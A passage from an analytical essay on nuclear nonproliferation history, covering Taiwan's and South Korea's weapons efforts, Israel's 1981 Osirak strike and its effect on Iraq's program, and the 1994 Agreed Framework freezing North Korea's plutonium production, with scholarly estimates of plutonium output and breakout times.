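Taiwan's program began in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test. Taiwan later bought a Canadian research reactor, the same model as India's. American analysts estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but they did not expect a deliverable weapon before 1978. In 1974 the CIA thought Taiwan could make a nuclear device in about five years, according to the Taipei Times (1999).

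Like South Korea, Taiwan needed a way to separate plutonium. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents American interventions in three successive years. In September 1976, after Washington obtained what it called conclusive evidence of a secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology, Taiwan promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". By January 1977, its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research was in touch with a Dutch firm about the same technology.

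American experts and an IAEA inspector visited the institute early that year. The inspector discovered an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover, but no one found any fuel missing. In March the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium and end all work that could lead to weapons material. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted the demands in April. Taiwan dropped the Dutch deal and closed a laboratory that could have separated small amounts of plutonium. It also shut down the reactor and told most of the institute's staff that this was for routine maintenance.

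This settlement left Taiwan with its reactor and its scientists. Washington let the reactor restart in 1978, subject to stronger safeguards and a plan to convert it to a fuel that posed less proliferation risk. That summer another American team found signs of secret enrichment research at a military institute. Chiang, now president, complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He then promised that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

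Washington broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 to recognize Beijing, and announced that it would end their defense treaty. American inspectors kept coming, but in the 1980s Taiwan again began building a plant to separate plutonium. The CIA learned of it from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute. Chang became an informant in 1984, according to *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's 2025 interview with him for CNN. He met an American officer every few months in safehouses around Taipei and photographed secret documents.

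The CIA took Chang and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988. Chiang died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the program. By March Taiwan had stopped work on the plant and shut down the research reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). American specialists dismantled the plant and oversaw the removal of irradiated fuel and heavy water. In 1974 the CIA had judged Taiwan to be about five years from a nuclear device, but fourteen years later Taiwan had not separated any plutonium.

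The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* says the American restrictions of the 1970s "proved essential" when Taiwan tried again. Washington also had an informant, Chang, inside the Taiwanese institute. David Albright, who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Cheung that Taiwan's cover stories had been "unbelievably good" and that Chang supplied evidence the Taiwanese could not deny. Lengthening Taiwan's route to plutonium would have been much less useful if nobody had noticed that Taiwan was following it.

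Taiwan has said since 1988 that it will not build nuclear weapons. But it kept much of its expertise, and in 1999 experts thought it might still be able to build one within a year.

### Hedging and buying time

Neither South Korea nor Taiwan moved directly from wanting a bomb to renouncing it. Levite argues in *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03) that nuclear reversal is usually gradual, and that governments often keep the option open as they retreat. He describes a strategy of "nuclear hedging", in which a government stays between pursuing the bomb and giving it up, and keeps the means to build one within reach.

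Levite concludes that buying time is the key component of a nonproliferation strategy. If a government hasn't firmly decided to build a nuclear weapon, outsiders can keep it short of a bomb while its reasons for wanting one weaken, without getting it to renounce nuclear weapons permanently. But Levite doesn't think time alone weakens those reasons. He attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged restraint, and he warns that some hedging states may resume their programs.

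*Delaying Doomsday* (2019), by the political scientist Rupal Mehta, examines what outsiders should do with the time a delay provides. Mehta argues that states are most likely to give up a program when the United States combines rewards with sanctions and the threat of force. The rewards should include something that lets a leader stop without losing face. She tests this with a statistical analysis of many countries and case studies of India, Iran and North Korea. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly finds the evidence convincing but notes that her data record only whether sanctions were present, so a travel ban on a few officials counts the same as a trade embargo. The reviewer also asks whether American threats made some governments want the bomb in the first place.

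South Korea's experience partly supports Mehta. Washington threatened loans and the alliance, and it offered nuclear cooperation and protection in return. It did not threaten war. Taiwan did face a threat of force, but from Beijing. Chang told CNN that China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had warned that he would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. Fear of a war with China helped persuade Chang to work with the CIA.

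Some statistical evidence suggests that hedging can make it easier to stop. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, used a multistate model, a method medical researchers use to follow patients through the stages of a disease. Their model treats having no program, pursuing a bomb and possessing one as separate stages, and estimates how likely a country is to move between them in either direction. The same factor can therefore make a country more likely both to advance and to turn back.

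A country with nuclear latency, the technical means to build a bomb, is more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to finish it, but it is also more likely to give one up. Mattiacci and Jones explain the last result by arguing that a government gives up less when it stops if it could easily resume the work.

If they are right, a delay measure that destroys a country's whole nuclear industry could make its government less willing to renounce the bomb. The United States did not ask South Korea to give up its whole industry. South Korea lost its reprocessing plant but kept its power reactors. Another possible explanation for the statistical result is that countries with advanced nuclear industries give up their programs more often because outsiders can do them more economic damage, not because they could restart easily. By 1978 South Korea had committed about five billion dollars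 to its reactors, and the US Export-Import Bank had provided most of the financing. The reactors gave South Korea a possible source of plutonium, but they also depended on financing that the United States could withhold.

Mattiacci and Jones also found that the nonproliferation regime (the treaty and the institutions around it) discourages countries without a program from starting one but makes countries that already have one less likely to stop. The second finding may arise because the regime deters less committed governments, so those that start anyway tend to be the most determined. In that case, it doesn't show that treaty pressure makes a given government more stubborn.

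### Did the delay matter?

A reversal can be credited to delay if a government still wants the bomb after outsiders block its path, then gives up because of something that happens during the extra time. South Korea fits this description fairly well. Park lost the French plant in 1976 but revived parts of the program in 1977, and his successor had strong reasons to end it. If the plant had gone ahead, Park might have had access to plutonium by the end of the decade, just as he was losing confidence in American protection.

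The alliance alone could also explain these events. Park suspended the program after the United States showed that it would defend South Korea, and revived parts of it when Carter planned to withdraw American troops. Chun ended it when he needed American support. Hayes and Moon think American demonstrations of commitment were the main reason Park backed down in 1976.

Choi and Lee give more weight to France. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with computers and ballistic missiles, and he held up approval of the reprocessing plant while he negotiated for that help. The French company told a South Korean official about the delay in December 1975, and Seoul canceled the next month. On their account, the United States delayed a South Korean bomb partly by helping France improve its own arsenal. Other scholars they discuss believe Park was willing to trade his program away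 before 1976 and was holding out for a better offer. If so, the United States may have delayed a bomb that he was already prepared to give up.

These explanations partly concern different decisions. France's reluctance helps explain why Park canceled the plant in January 1976, but not why he waited until December to suspend the weapon design work. Park's reasons remain uncertain because few internal records of Project 890 are available. The Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History* notes that historians rely on interviews and press reports instead.

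Comparisons with Pakistan and Japan help a little. In 1974 France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea canceled its purchase, and France later backed out of the sale to Pakistan. Pakistan switched to enriching uranium and built a bomb. It had much less American protection to lose than South Korea did, and its main rival, India, had already tested a nuclear device. Japan got its reprocessing plant and has never built a weapon, but it had American protection and a public strongly opposed to nuclear arms. Whether a country got a plant therefore did not by itself determine whether it built a bomb. Park's government would have been a more worrying owner than Japan's, since it already had people designing a warhead.

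Sweden gave up its pursuit of a bomb mainly for domestic reasons. Its military researchers began studying one in the 1940s, and Sweden had its own uranium and reactors. In the late 1950s the governing Social Democrats were deeply divided over whether to build a bomb, so the government postponed the decision and allowed research into defense against nuclear weapons, which also kept the option open. Support for a bomb faded, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Delay mattered here too, but Swedish politicians created most of it themselves, so counting Sweden as a success for foreign pressure would exaggerate what outsiders can achieve.

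Taiwan is the best evidence that delay imposed from outside matters. American leverage produced promises in 1976, 1977 and 1978 but did not by itself end Taiwan's ambition, and Taiwan was building a secret plutonium plant again in the 1980s. Because of the earlier restrictions, it still had no separated plutonium in 1988, when Washington had solid evidence and Taiwan had a new president willing to cooperate.

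Taiwan may never have intended to build a bomb, however. The American analysts of 1972 doubted that it would test or stockpile weapons, and Cheung reports that its leaders wanted only the ability to build them quickly. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains why a government might be satisfied with that. An enemy may hold back because an attack could prompt the state to build a weapon and retaliate later, or because the enemy can't be sure the state doesn't already have one. If Taiwan wanted only this ability, American pressure kept it from getting close enough to a bomb to build one in a crisis. That was still useful to Washington, because a crisis with China was the most likely reason for Taiwan to decide to build one.

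## Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor

Israel had none of the leverage over Iraq that the United States had over South Korea and Taiwan. After Iraq bought a research reactor from France, Israel spent years trying to stop the project through diplomacy and sabotage, then bombed the reactor on 7 June 1981. Because Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, many officials have treated the raid as proof that a strike can delay a weapons program long enough to matter. But some scholars who have studied Iraqi sources think the raid sped up Iraq's effort to build a bomb.

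### The reactor and the raid

Saddam Hussein took over Iraq's atomic energy committee in 1973, six years before he became president. His government asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight weapons a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a less productive research reactor, as Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). The French called it Osirak, combining the name of its Osiris design with Iraq, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz 1. Italy sold Iraq a fuel laboratory and "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians can separate plutonium from irradiated uranium.

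Osirak's fuel was also a concern because the contract called for uranium enriched to 93%, which is suitable for a bomb. France tried to substitute Caramel fuel, enriched to about 7%, but Iraq refused it and it was not yet commercially available. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of the 93% fuel, less than half a significant quantity. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) describes a declassified cable in which a French official told American diplomats that France, without telling Iraq, was irradiating the fuel before shipping it. He said this made it unusable in a weapon.

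Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors could visit the reactor, and French technicians were to work there every day, but this did not reassure Israel. Saddam had publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon" in 1975. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) reports that Israeli leaders also doubted that they and Saddam could deter each other as the superpowers did. Ford, a US Air Force officer who interviewed senior Israelis, counts seven years of diplomacy and covert action before the raid.

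In spring 1979 Israeli agents bombed the reactor core as it awaited shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer, but they only damaged it. Iranian jets attacked the Osirak site in September 1980, soon after the Iran-Iraq war began, and hit only secondary buildings (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, 2025). By then the American ambassador to Israel, Samuel Lewis, had warned Washington that Prime Minister Menachem Begin might attack. His warnings apparently never reached the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981 (National Security Archive briefing, reprinted by Shafaq News as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, 2021).

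Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor had not yet started up, and Israel said it had struck early to avoid spreading radiation. Begin also faced an election three weeks later and feared that a Labor government would shelve the plan, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States suspended deliveries of F-16s to Israel for a few months. Israel's policy of denying nuclear weapons to hostile neighbors became known as the Begin Doctrine, and in 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria under it.

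### Whether Osirak could have produced a bomb in secret

Iraq could have made plutonium at Osirak only by placing natural uranium in empty positions in the core or in a "blanket" around it. Estimates of the yield differed widely. The table combines the estimates Reiter collected with two from a CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). The last column is calculated from the yields, using 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity.

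| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in the core only | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |

On all these estimates Iraq could eventually have made enough plutonium for a bomb, so the dispute is mainly about whether anyone would have noticed. Reiter argues that the French or the IAEA almost certainly would have. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods, some weighing 20 kg, in and out of the reactor pool, with about 1,200 movements in all. French technicians filed daily reports, inspectors would have come every two to four weeks, and the IAEA would probably have installed cameras. The CIA thought a blanket would be very difficult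 to hide. It would also have required about six loads of French fuel instead of the usual three or four, and France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it suspected anything.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and others expected inspections to fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months after the Iranian raid in 1980. Critics said Iraq could also move uranium between visits, or black out the building to defeat the cameras and blame the war. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, once said the Iraqis had expected to evade inspection, but in 2003 he conceded that it was "difficult to cheat using that reactor". Reiter counters that some French technicians stayed at the site throughout the 1980 interruption and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

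This reply relies heavily on the French. Their contract guaranteed their technicians access only until 1989, and after that detection would have depended more on the IAEA and on France's records of fuel use. Iraq could also have expelled everyone and made plutonium openly. But at the Iraqi scientists' estimate of 2 kg a year, it would have needed about four years to make enough for one bomb, with no new fuel from France. Even the Israeli estimate implied a breakout time of about a year. Other states would have had time to respond, though Israel believed that bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radiation.

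### Iraq's program from 1981 to 1990

Political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives the most detailed account of the strike's aftermath in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), drawing on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists. She concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. She describes Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapons capability as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields).

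Saddam reacted within months. Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. In September 1981, Saddam brought him back and told him to build a weapon in secret. In an article quoted by the New Statesman, Braut-Hegghammer dates the covert program to that month and says it had its own organization, its own staff, and ample funding.

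After losing Osirak, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. Jafar's new office chose electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply, so collectors can catch them separately. The United States had used this method to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It was expensive and labor-intensive, but its principles were published and export controls did not cover the main equipment, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). Iraq initially considered centrifuges too difficult.

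For six years the program achieved little. In 1985 the scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, according to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016). In 1984 or 1985, after talks with France about rebuilding Osirak had failed, Iraq began a project to build a secret plutonium reactor. The project never got beyond studies, and Iraq dropped it in 1988 to save resources for enrichment, according to *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (IAEA, 1996).

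The program sped up in the late 1980s. Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm in 1987 to build its first electromagnetic plant, at Al Tarmiya. Saddam put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge, and Kamil's contacts gave the program access to German centrifuge experts. But when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Al Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule and Iraq had only one working centrifuge.

Braut-Hegghammer says Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by then. It had trained staff, prototypes and a plant under construction, but it had not produced weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA thought Iraq could not have made a bomb from its own uranium before late 1992, and Braut-Hegghammer puts the date in the mid-1990s. According to the Washington Institute, inspectors' estimates of how close Iraq had been ranged from months to three or four years.

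Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. These figures come from Hamza and Jafar, and several people who knew Hamza's work, including Albright, have accused him of exaggerating. The figure of 7,000 scientists is plausible, because the CIA estimated in 1993 that Iraq still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The $10 billion is less certain, since Albright puts the cost of the enrichment program, by far the largest part of the effort, at more than $1 billion.

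The dates are firmer, because inspectors could compare Iraq's declarations with many captured and surrendered documents. But they pose a difficulty for Braut-Hegghammer's account, because Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to enrich uranium in late 1981 but did not formally decide to build nuclear weapons until 1988. Given what Saddam told Jafar, the 1981 decision was probably in effect a decision to seek a bomb, but Iraq did not begin serious work on the weapon itself for several years.

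### The case that the strike accelerated Iraq's program

The claim that the strike accelerated Iraq's program rests on four premises: that Saddam had made little effort to get a bomb before the raid, that he became more determined after it, that outsiders could see less of what he was doing, and that the secret program came closer to producing a bomb than the reactor would have.

Iraqi scientists support the idea that little was happening before 1981. Ynetnews quotes one of them, Imad Khadduri, as saying that they were "only dabbling" in calculations until the attack, and that an order to build the bomb came soon after. But captured Iraqi records show that Saddam already wanted a bomb. In a June 1978 speech, he said that Israel could stop any Arab advance by threatening to use its nuclear weapons, so the Arabs needed their own. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*,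 conclude from such records that he saw the bomb mainly as a way to fight a long conventional war against Israel and take back the territory it had occupied in 1967.

Both accounts can be right, because Saddam could want a bomb without having organized a program to build one. In March 1979 he told senior officials that Iraq should press the Soviet Union for a weapon, adding "we only want one weapon", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011). He would have had less reason to ask Moscow if he had expected his own scientists to supply a bomb soon. But the records weaken the acceleration argument, because a leader with these aims might well have organized a program later even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

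The evidence that the raid made Saddam more determined is stronger. He freed Jafar, and Iraq created the enrichment office within months. Jafar later told inspectors that the attack had been a "good catalyst" and that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without it. In August 1981 the State Department's intelligence branch suggested that the raid might have heightened Iraq's interest in a nuclear weapon. But the CIA concluded in 1983 that Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed. Jafar and his colleagues also had a motive to blame Israel for a program they had run. Iraq's war with Iran, which began nine months before the raid, gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, and it is hard to separate the war's effect from the raid's in the records.

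Outsiders lost sight of much of Iraq's work. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have watched Osirak, but nobody inspected the enrichment sites. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as cover, telling him, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them". In June 1983, almost two years after the secret program began, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq.

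Defenders of the strike can answer that Iraq would have pursued weapons in secret anyway once inspectors had made Osirak useless for making them. Albright writes that Iraq probably intended to secretly use or copy its foreign-supplied plants. Reiter accepts that successful inspections might have pushed Iraq toward secrecy, but thinks the strike probably made this happen sooner. So even if the defenders are right, without the raid outsiders might have been able to watch Iraq's main nuclear project for several more years.

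The remaining premise is that the secret program got further than Osirak would have. Jeremy Tamsett, whose article Reiter calls the best defense of the raid, argues the reverse. He says that destroying the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was the slower route. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed Osirak could produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, far above the other estimates, and that France would have cut off the fuel before Iraq had made much. On this view, Osirak would not have given Iraq a bomb, and the strike pushed Iraq into an enrichment program that nobody was monitoring.

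Reiter also argues that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its scientists had not solved problems such as shaping the explosive charges. This argument is less persuasive, because Albright reports that Iraq timed its 1988 decision to build weapons around the uranium it expected within a few years. If Iraq had expected plutonium in the mid-1980s, it might have started work on the weapon earlier.

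### Kuwait and the inspectors

Iraq's weapons program ended because of an unrelated war, which began when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Soon after the invasion, Iraq's leadership ordered a crash program to build one bomb within six months. Iraq would take the highly enriched fuel that was under IAEA safeguards, enrich part of it further and turn it into a weapon. The fuel included the 12 kg that France had sent for Osirak, which had survived the raid. In 1983 the CIA had written that the raid had removed Iraq's option of diverting this fuel until it rebuilt the reactor. The crash program showed that this was too optimistic.

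The crash program was several months behind schedule when the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq might otherwise have finished a device between the summer and the end of that year, although one small enough for a missile would have taken significantly longer. The bombing stopped most of the work but did not reach everything. Alaa Al-Tamimi, a former official of Iraq's nuclear agency, said the coalition did not target the secret program because it lacked intelligence on it (MEMRI, *Former Iraqi Nuclear Agency Official Dr. Alaa Al-Tamimi*, 2024).

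After the war, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons program and gave inspectors far broader powers than they had under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors began work in May 1991 and over several years found and destroyed the enrichment program. They learned of the crash program only in 1995, after Kamil defected. By 1997 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material.

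Braut-Hegghammer thinks Saddam would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait. Israel's 1981 bombing destroyed one building and left Iraq's government free to start again, while the coalition's victory in 1991 allowed inspectors to search the country for years.

### Whether the strike deserves credit for the time

Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, argues that Israel set Iraq back just long enough that Saddam had no bomb when the Gulf War came, so the war and the inspections could stop him from ever getting one. Israel could not have foreseen the invasion of Kuwait, but one reason to delay a program is to allow time for events that nobody can predict.

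The argument requires that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 without the strike. Ford estimates that the strike gave Israel at least five to ten years without an Iraqi nuclear threat. But Iraq might have taken that long to build a bomb anyway, depending on what France, the inspectors and Saddam would have done.

| What would have happened without the strike | Iraq's position in early 1991 | What the strike did |
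|---|---|---|
| Iraq secretly makes 2 kg of plutonium a year from 1982 | About 18 kg, or two significant quantities | Delayed a bomb by years |
| Osirak makes no plutonium for weapons, and Iraq starts secret enrichment in 1981 anyway | About where it was | Made little difference |
| Osirak makes no plutonium for weapons, and Iraq starts secret enrichment several years later | Further from a bomb | Sped Iraq up |
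| Osirak makes no plutonium for weapons, and Iraq never starts secret enrichment | No weapons program | Started a program |

The first possibility is unlikely, because Iraq would have had to deceive both the French and the IAEA for years. The last is also hard to believe, given what Saddam said in 1978 and 1979. The choice between the other two depends on how soon Saddam would have ordered secret enrichment if Israel had not attacked. Jafar's testimony and the timing of the 1981 decisions suggest he would have done so later, so the strike more likely sped up the covert program than delayed it. How many years it saved Iraq is a guess, because the war with Iran was consuming Iraq's money and the program wasted most of its first six years.

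Another argument for the strike is that it may have kept Iraq from accumulating more uranium it could use in a bomb. The crash program of 1990 showed that Saddam was willing to seize safeguarded material in a crisis. If Osirak had run for most of the 1980s and France had kept supplying 93% fuel, Iraq might have had several used loads to seize in addition to the one it had received. Iraq would have had to separate the uranium chemically, but it was already planning to do that with the fuel it had. France might instead have switched to Caramel once it was available, which would have removed this danger. It announced such a switch for any rebuilt reactor about six months after the raid, but nobody has established whether the raid influenced the decision.

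One case cannot show whether strikes usually accelerate nuclear programs, and researchers have also studied the question by comparing many attacks. In Iraq, the acceleration depended partly on what outsiders did after the strike. Braut-Hegghammer's sources describe a weak, badly run program that took six years to get organized. Foreign governments could have used those years to block its purchases or expose it, as the United States did in Taiwan, but they did not know it existed. German and Yugoslav firms were still helping to build it in the late 1980s.

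## The 1994 freeze on North Korea's plutonium program

By 1994 North Korea had a reactor and a separation plant that together could supply about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, a capability Iraq never acquired. The United States considered bombing them, as Israel had bombed Osirak, but chose to pay North Korea to shut them down. The shutdown lasted eight years. North Korea then restarted the plants and tested a bomb in 2006, so the deal caused a long delay but did not lead North Korea to give up its program.

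### The crisis of 1993 and 1994

The Soviet Union trained North Korean nuclear specialists and, in the 1960s, built them a research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. For their own program, the North Koreans chose gas-graphite reactors and copied a British design whose specifications were public. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010, calls this a logical choice for a country that could not enrich uranium, because such reactors run on natural uranium (*Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises*, 2010). It was also the best choice for a country that wanted the option of a bomb, because these reactors can make weapons-grade plutonium while generating electricity. The first one, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, started up in 1986 and made about 6 kg of plutonium a year. By the early 1990s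 North Korea was building two more, of 50 and 200 megawatts.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because Moscow made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. It kept IAEA inspectors out of its new plants until 1992. The inspectors' measurements contradicted its account of its past plutonium work, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

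Nobody outside North Korea knew how much plutonium it already had. US intelligence believed technicians had secretly removed fuel during a 70-day reactor shutdown in 1989. The State Department thought this had yielded 6 to 8 kg, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*. Japanese intelligence reportedly put the total at 16 to 24 kg, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework*. In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor again, removing fuel that held another 20 to 30 kg.

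William Perry, the US secretary of defense, had the Pentagon plan an air strike to destroy the Yongbyon plants. He expected the strike to succeed but feared it would start a second Korean War. North Korean artillery near the border could destroy Seoul, so a war would have done far more harm to the United States and South Korea than the raid on Osirak did to Israel. The Clinton administration was preparing sanctions and reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and negotiated a freeze with North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung. Kim died the next month, and his son Kim Jong Il took over.

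### What the two sides agreed

In Geneva on 21 October, American and North Korean negotiators signed the *Agreed Framework* (1994), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database. North Korea agreed to freeze its gas-graphite reactors and related plants within a month and to let the IAEA monitor them. It shut down the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel plant, and stopped work on the two larger reactors. American technicians sealed the 8,000 spent fuel rods in cans and left them in a pool at Yongbyon until the two governments could arrange to remove them from the country.

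In return, the United States promised to organize a consortium that would supply two light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive shipments of heavy fuel oil, which would rise to 500,000 tons a year. The two governments also promised to lower trade barriers within three months, open liaison offices and move toward normal relations. According to Hecker, North Korea saw these political promises as the most important part of the deal, while the United States saw the deal mainly as a nonproliferation agreement.

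North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until the consortium had built a significant portion of the new reactors, and it did not have to finish dismantling its old plants until the new reactors were complete. Any delay in construction therefore delayed the inspections and the dismantling.

The agreement did not mention uranium enrichment. It committed North Korea to take steps to implement an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, but under the freeze the IAEA monitored only the plutonium plants.

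Critics in Congress objected that light-water reactors make plutonium too. A House committee calculated that the two new ones could make enough for 65 bombs a year. Albright and Higgins (2000), in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, accepted the quantity but pointed out that North Korea had no suitable plant for separating plutonium from this kind of fuel. Such a plant would violate the agreement, and one large enough to handle the reactors' full output would be easy to detect.

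### How much plutonium the freeze held back

A minimum estimate includes only the reactor North Korea already had. At 6 kg a year, the reactor would have made 48 kg of plutonium over the eight years, in addition to the 20 to 30 kg in the rods. Hecker estimates that North Korea had separated 2 to 10 kg before the freeze. Without the freeze, it could therefore have had 70 to 88 kg by the end of 2002.

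A larger estimate includes the unfinished reactors. Albright and Higgins thought all three reactors would probably have been capable of making weapons-grade plutonium by about 2000. Together they would have produced 210 to 280 kg a year, enough for about 40 to 55 bombs at 5 kg each. But the reprocessing plant could separate only 60 to 70 kg a year. A second line then under construction would have doubled that, which would be enough for 24 to 28 bombs a year unless North Korea expanded the plant further. *Going Critical* (Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, 2004), an account of the crisis by three former US officials, gives a similar figure of about thirty a year.

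The table applies these figures to the end of 2002. Its last row assumes that all three reactors ran from the start of 2001 and that the plant separated 120 to 140 kg in both 2001 and 2002. The bomb counts use two amounts of plutonium per bomb: Albright and Higgins's 5 kg and the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

| Case | Separated plutonium, end of 2002 | Bombs at 5 kg | Bombs at 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
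| With the freeze | 2–10 kg | 0–2 | 0–1 |
| No freeze, small reactor only | 70–88 kg | 14–17 | 8–11 |
| No freeze, all three reactors from 2001 | about 300–360 kg | about 60–70 | about 37–45 |

Projections over longer periods are much larger. Albright and Higgins calculated that the three reactors would have made enough plutonium for 350 to 500 weapons by 2007. Hecker estimated in 2010 that an unchecked program could have produced an arsenal of "a hundred or more".

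The claim that the freeze held back dozens of bombs therefore depends on the two large reactors, which North Korea might not have finished on time. It had lost its Soviet-bloc aid, and a series of natural disasters in the 1990s crippled its industry. It never completed either reactor after the freeze ended. Neglect during the eight-year freeze may be part of the reason, since Hecker found that equipment in the fuel plant had badly corroded in that time. About a dozen bombs is a safer estimate of what the freeze prevented by 2002. That would still have been a much larger arsenal than the one or two weapons the CIA thought North Korea might have.

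The freeze did much less to lengthen breakout time. North Korea kept both the rods and the plant that could process them. Once running again, the plant could separate 60 to 70 kg of plutonium a year, so it needed only six or seven weeks to separate 8 kg. The agreement kept North Korea's stock of plutonium small, but the country could enlarge it within months of expelling the inspectors.

### The uranium route

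While inspectors watched Yongbyon, North Korea looked for another way to make fissile material. In the late 1990s it reportedly acquired centrifuge technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment program. Hecker cites the memoir of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's former president, for this. He also notes that North Korea bought aluminum tubes from Russia that were suitable for centrifuges.

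In a November 2002 estimate posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the CIA said North Korea had started its centrifuge program about two years earlier. It said the country began seeking materials in large quantities in 2001 and was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

Centrifuges suited a country under inspection because they are easier to hide than a reactor. A reactor gives off heat, and American satellites had spotted the one at Yongbyon during its construction. A centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. By halting the plutonium program, the freeze gave North Korea a reason to develop a method that was harder to detect, much as the loss of Osirak had pushed Iraq toward secret enrichment. But Hecker believes North Korea had experimented with enrichment for decades, so the freeze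 probably did not create its interest in uranium.

### The collapse and the first test

The administration of President George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, strongly opposed the agreement. In October 2002 Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. Kang Sok-ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework for North Korea, replied that if his country disarmed under American pressure, "then we will become like Yugoslavia or Afghanistan's Taliban". North Korea later denied that it had ever tried to enrich uranium.

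The United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments on 14 November, according to *Did North Korea Cheat*. PBS reports that North Korea turned off the monitoring equipment and expelled the inspectors in December, and restarted the reactor about three months later. In 2003 it became the first country to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Hecker visited Yongbyon in January 2004, his hosts let him hold a sealed jar containing nearly half a pound of plutonium. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that many analysts assumed North Korea had reprocessed all 8,000 rods, which would have yielded enough plutonium for six or eight weapons.

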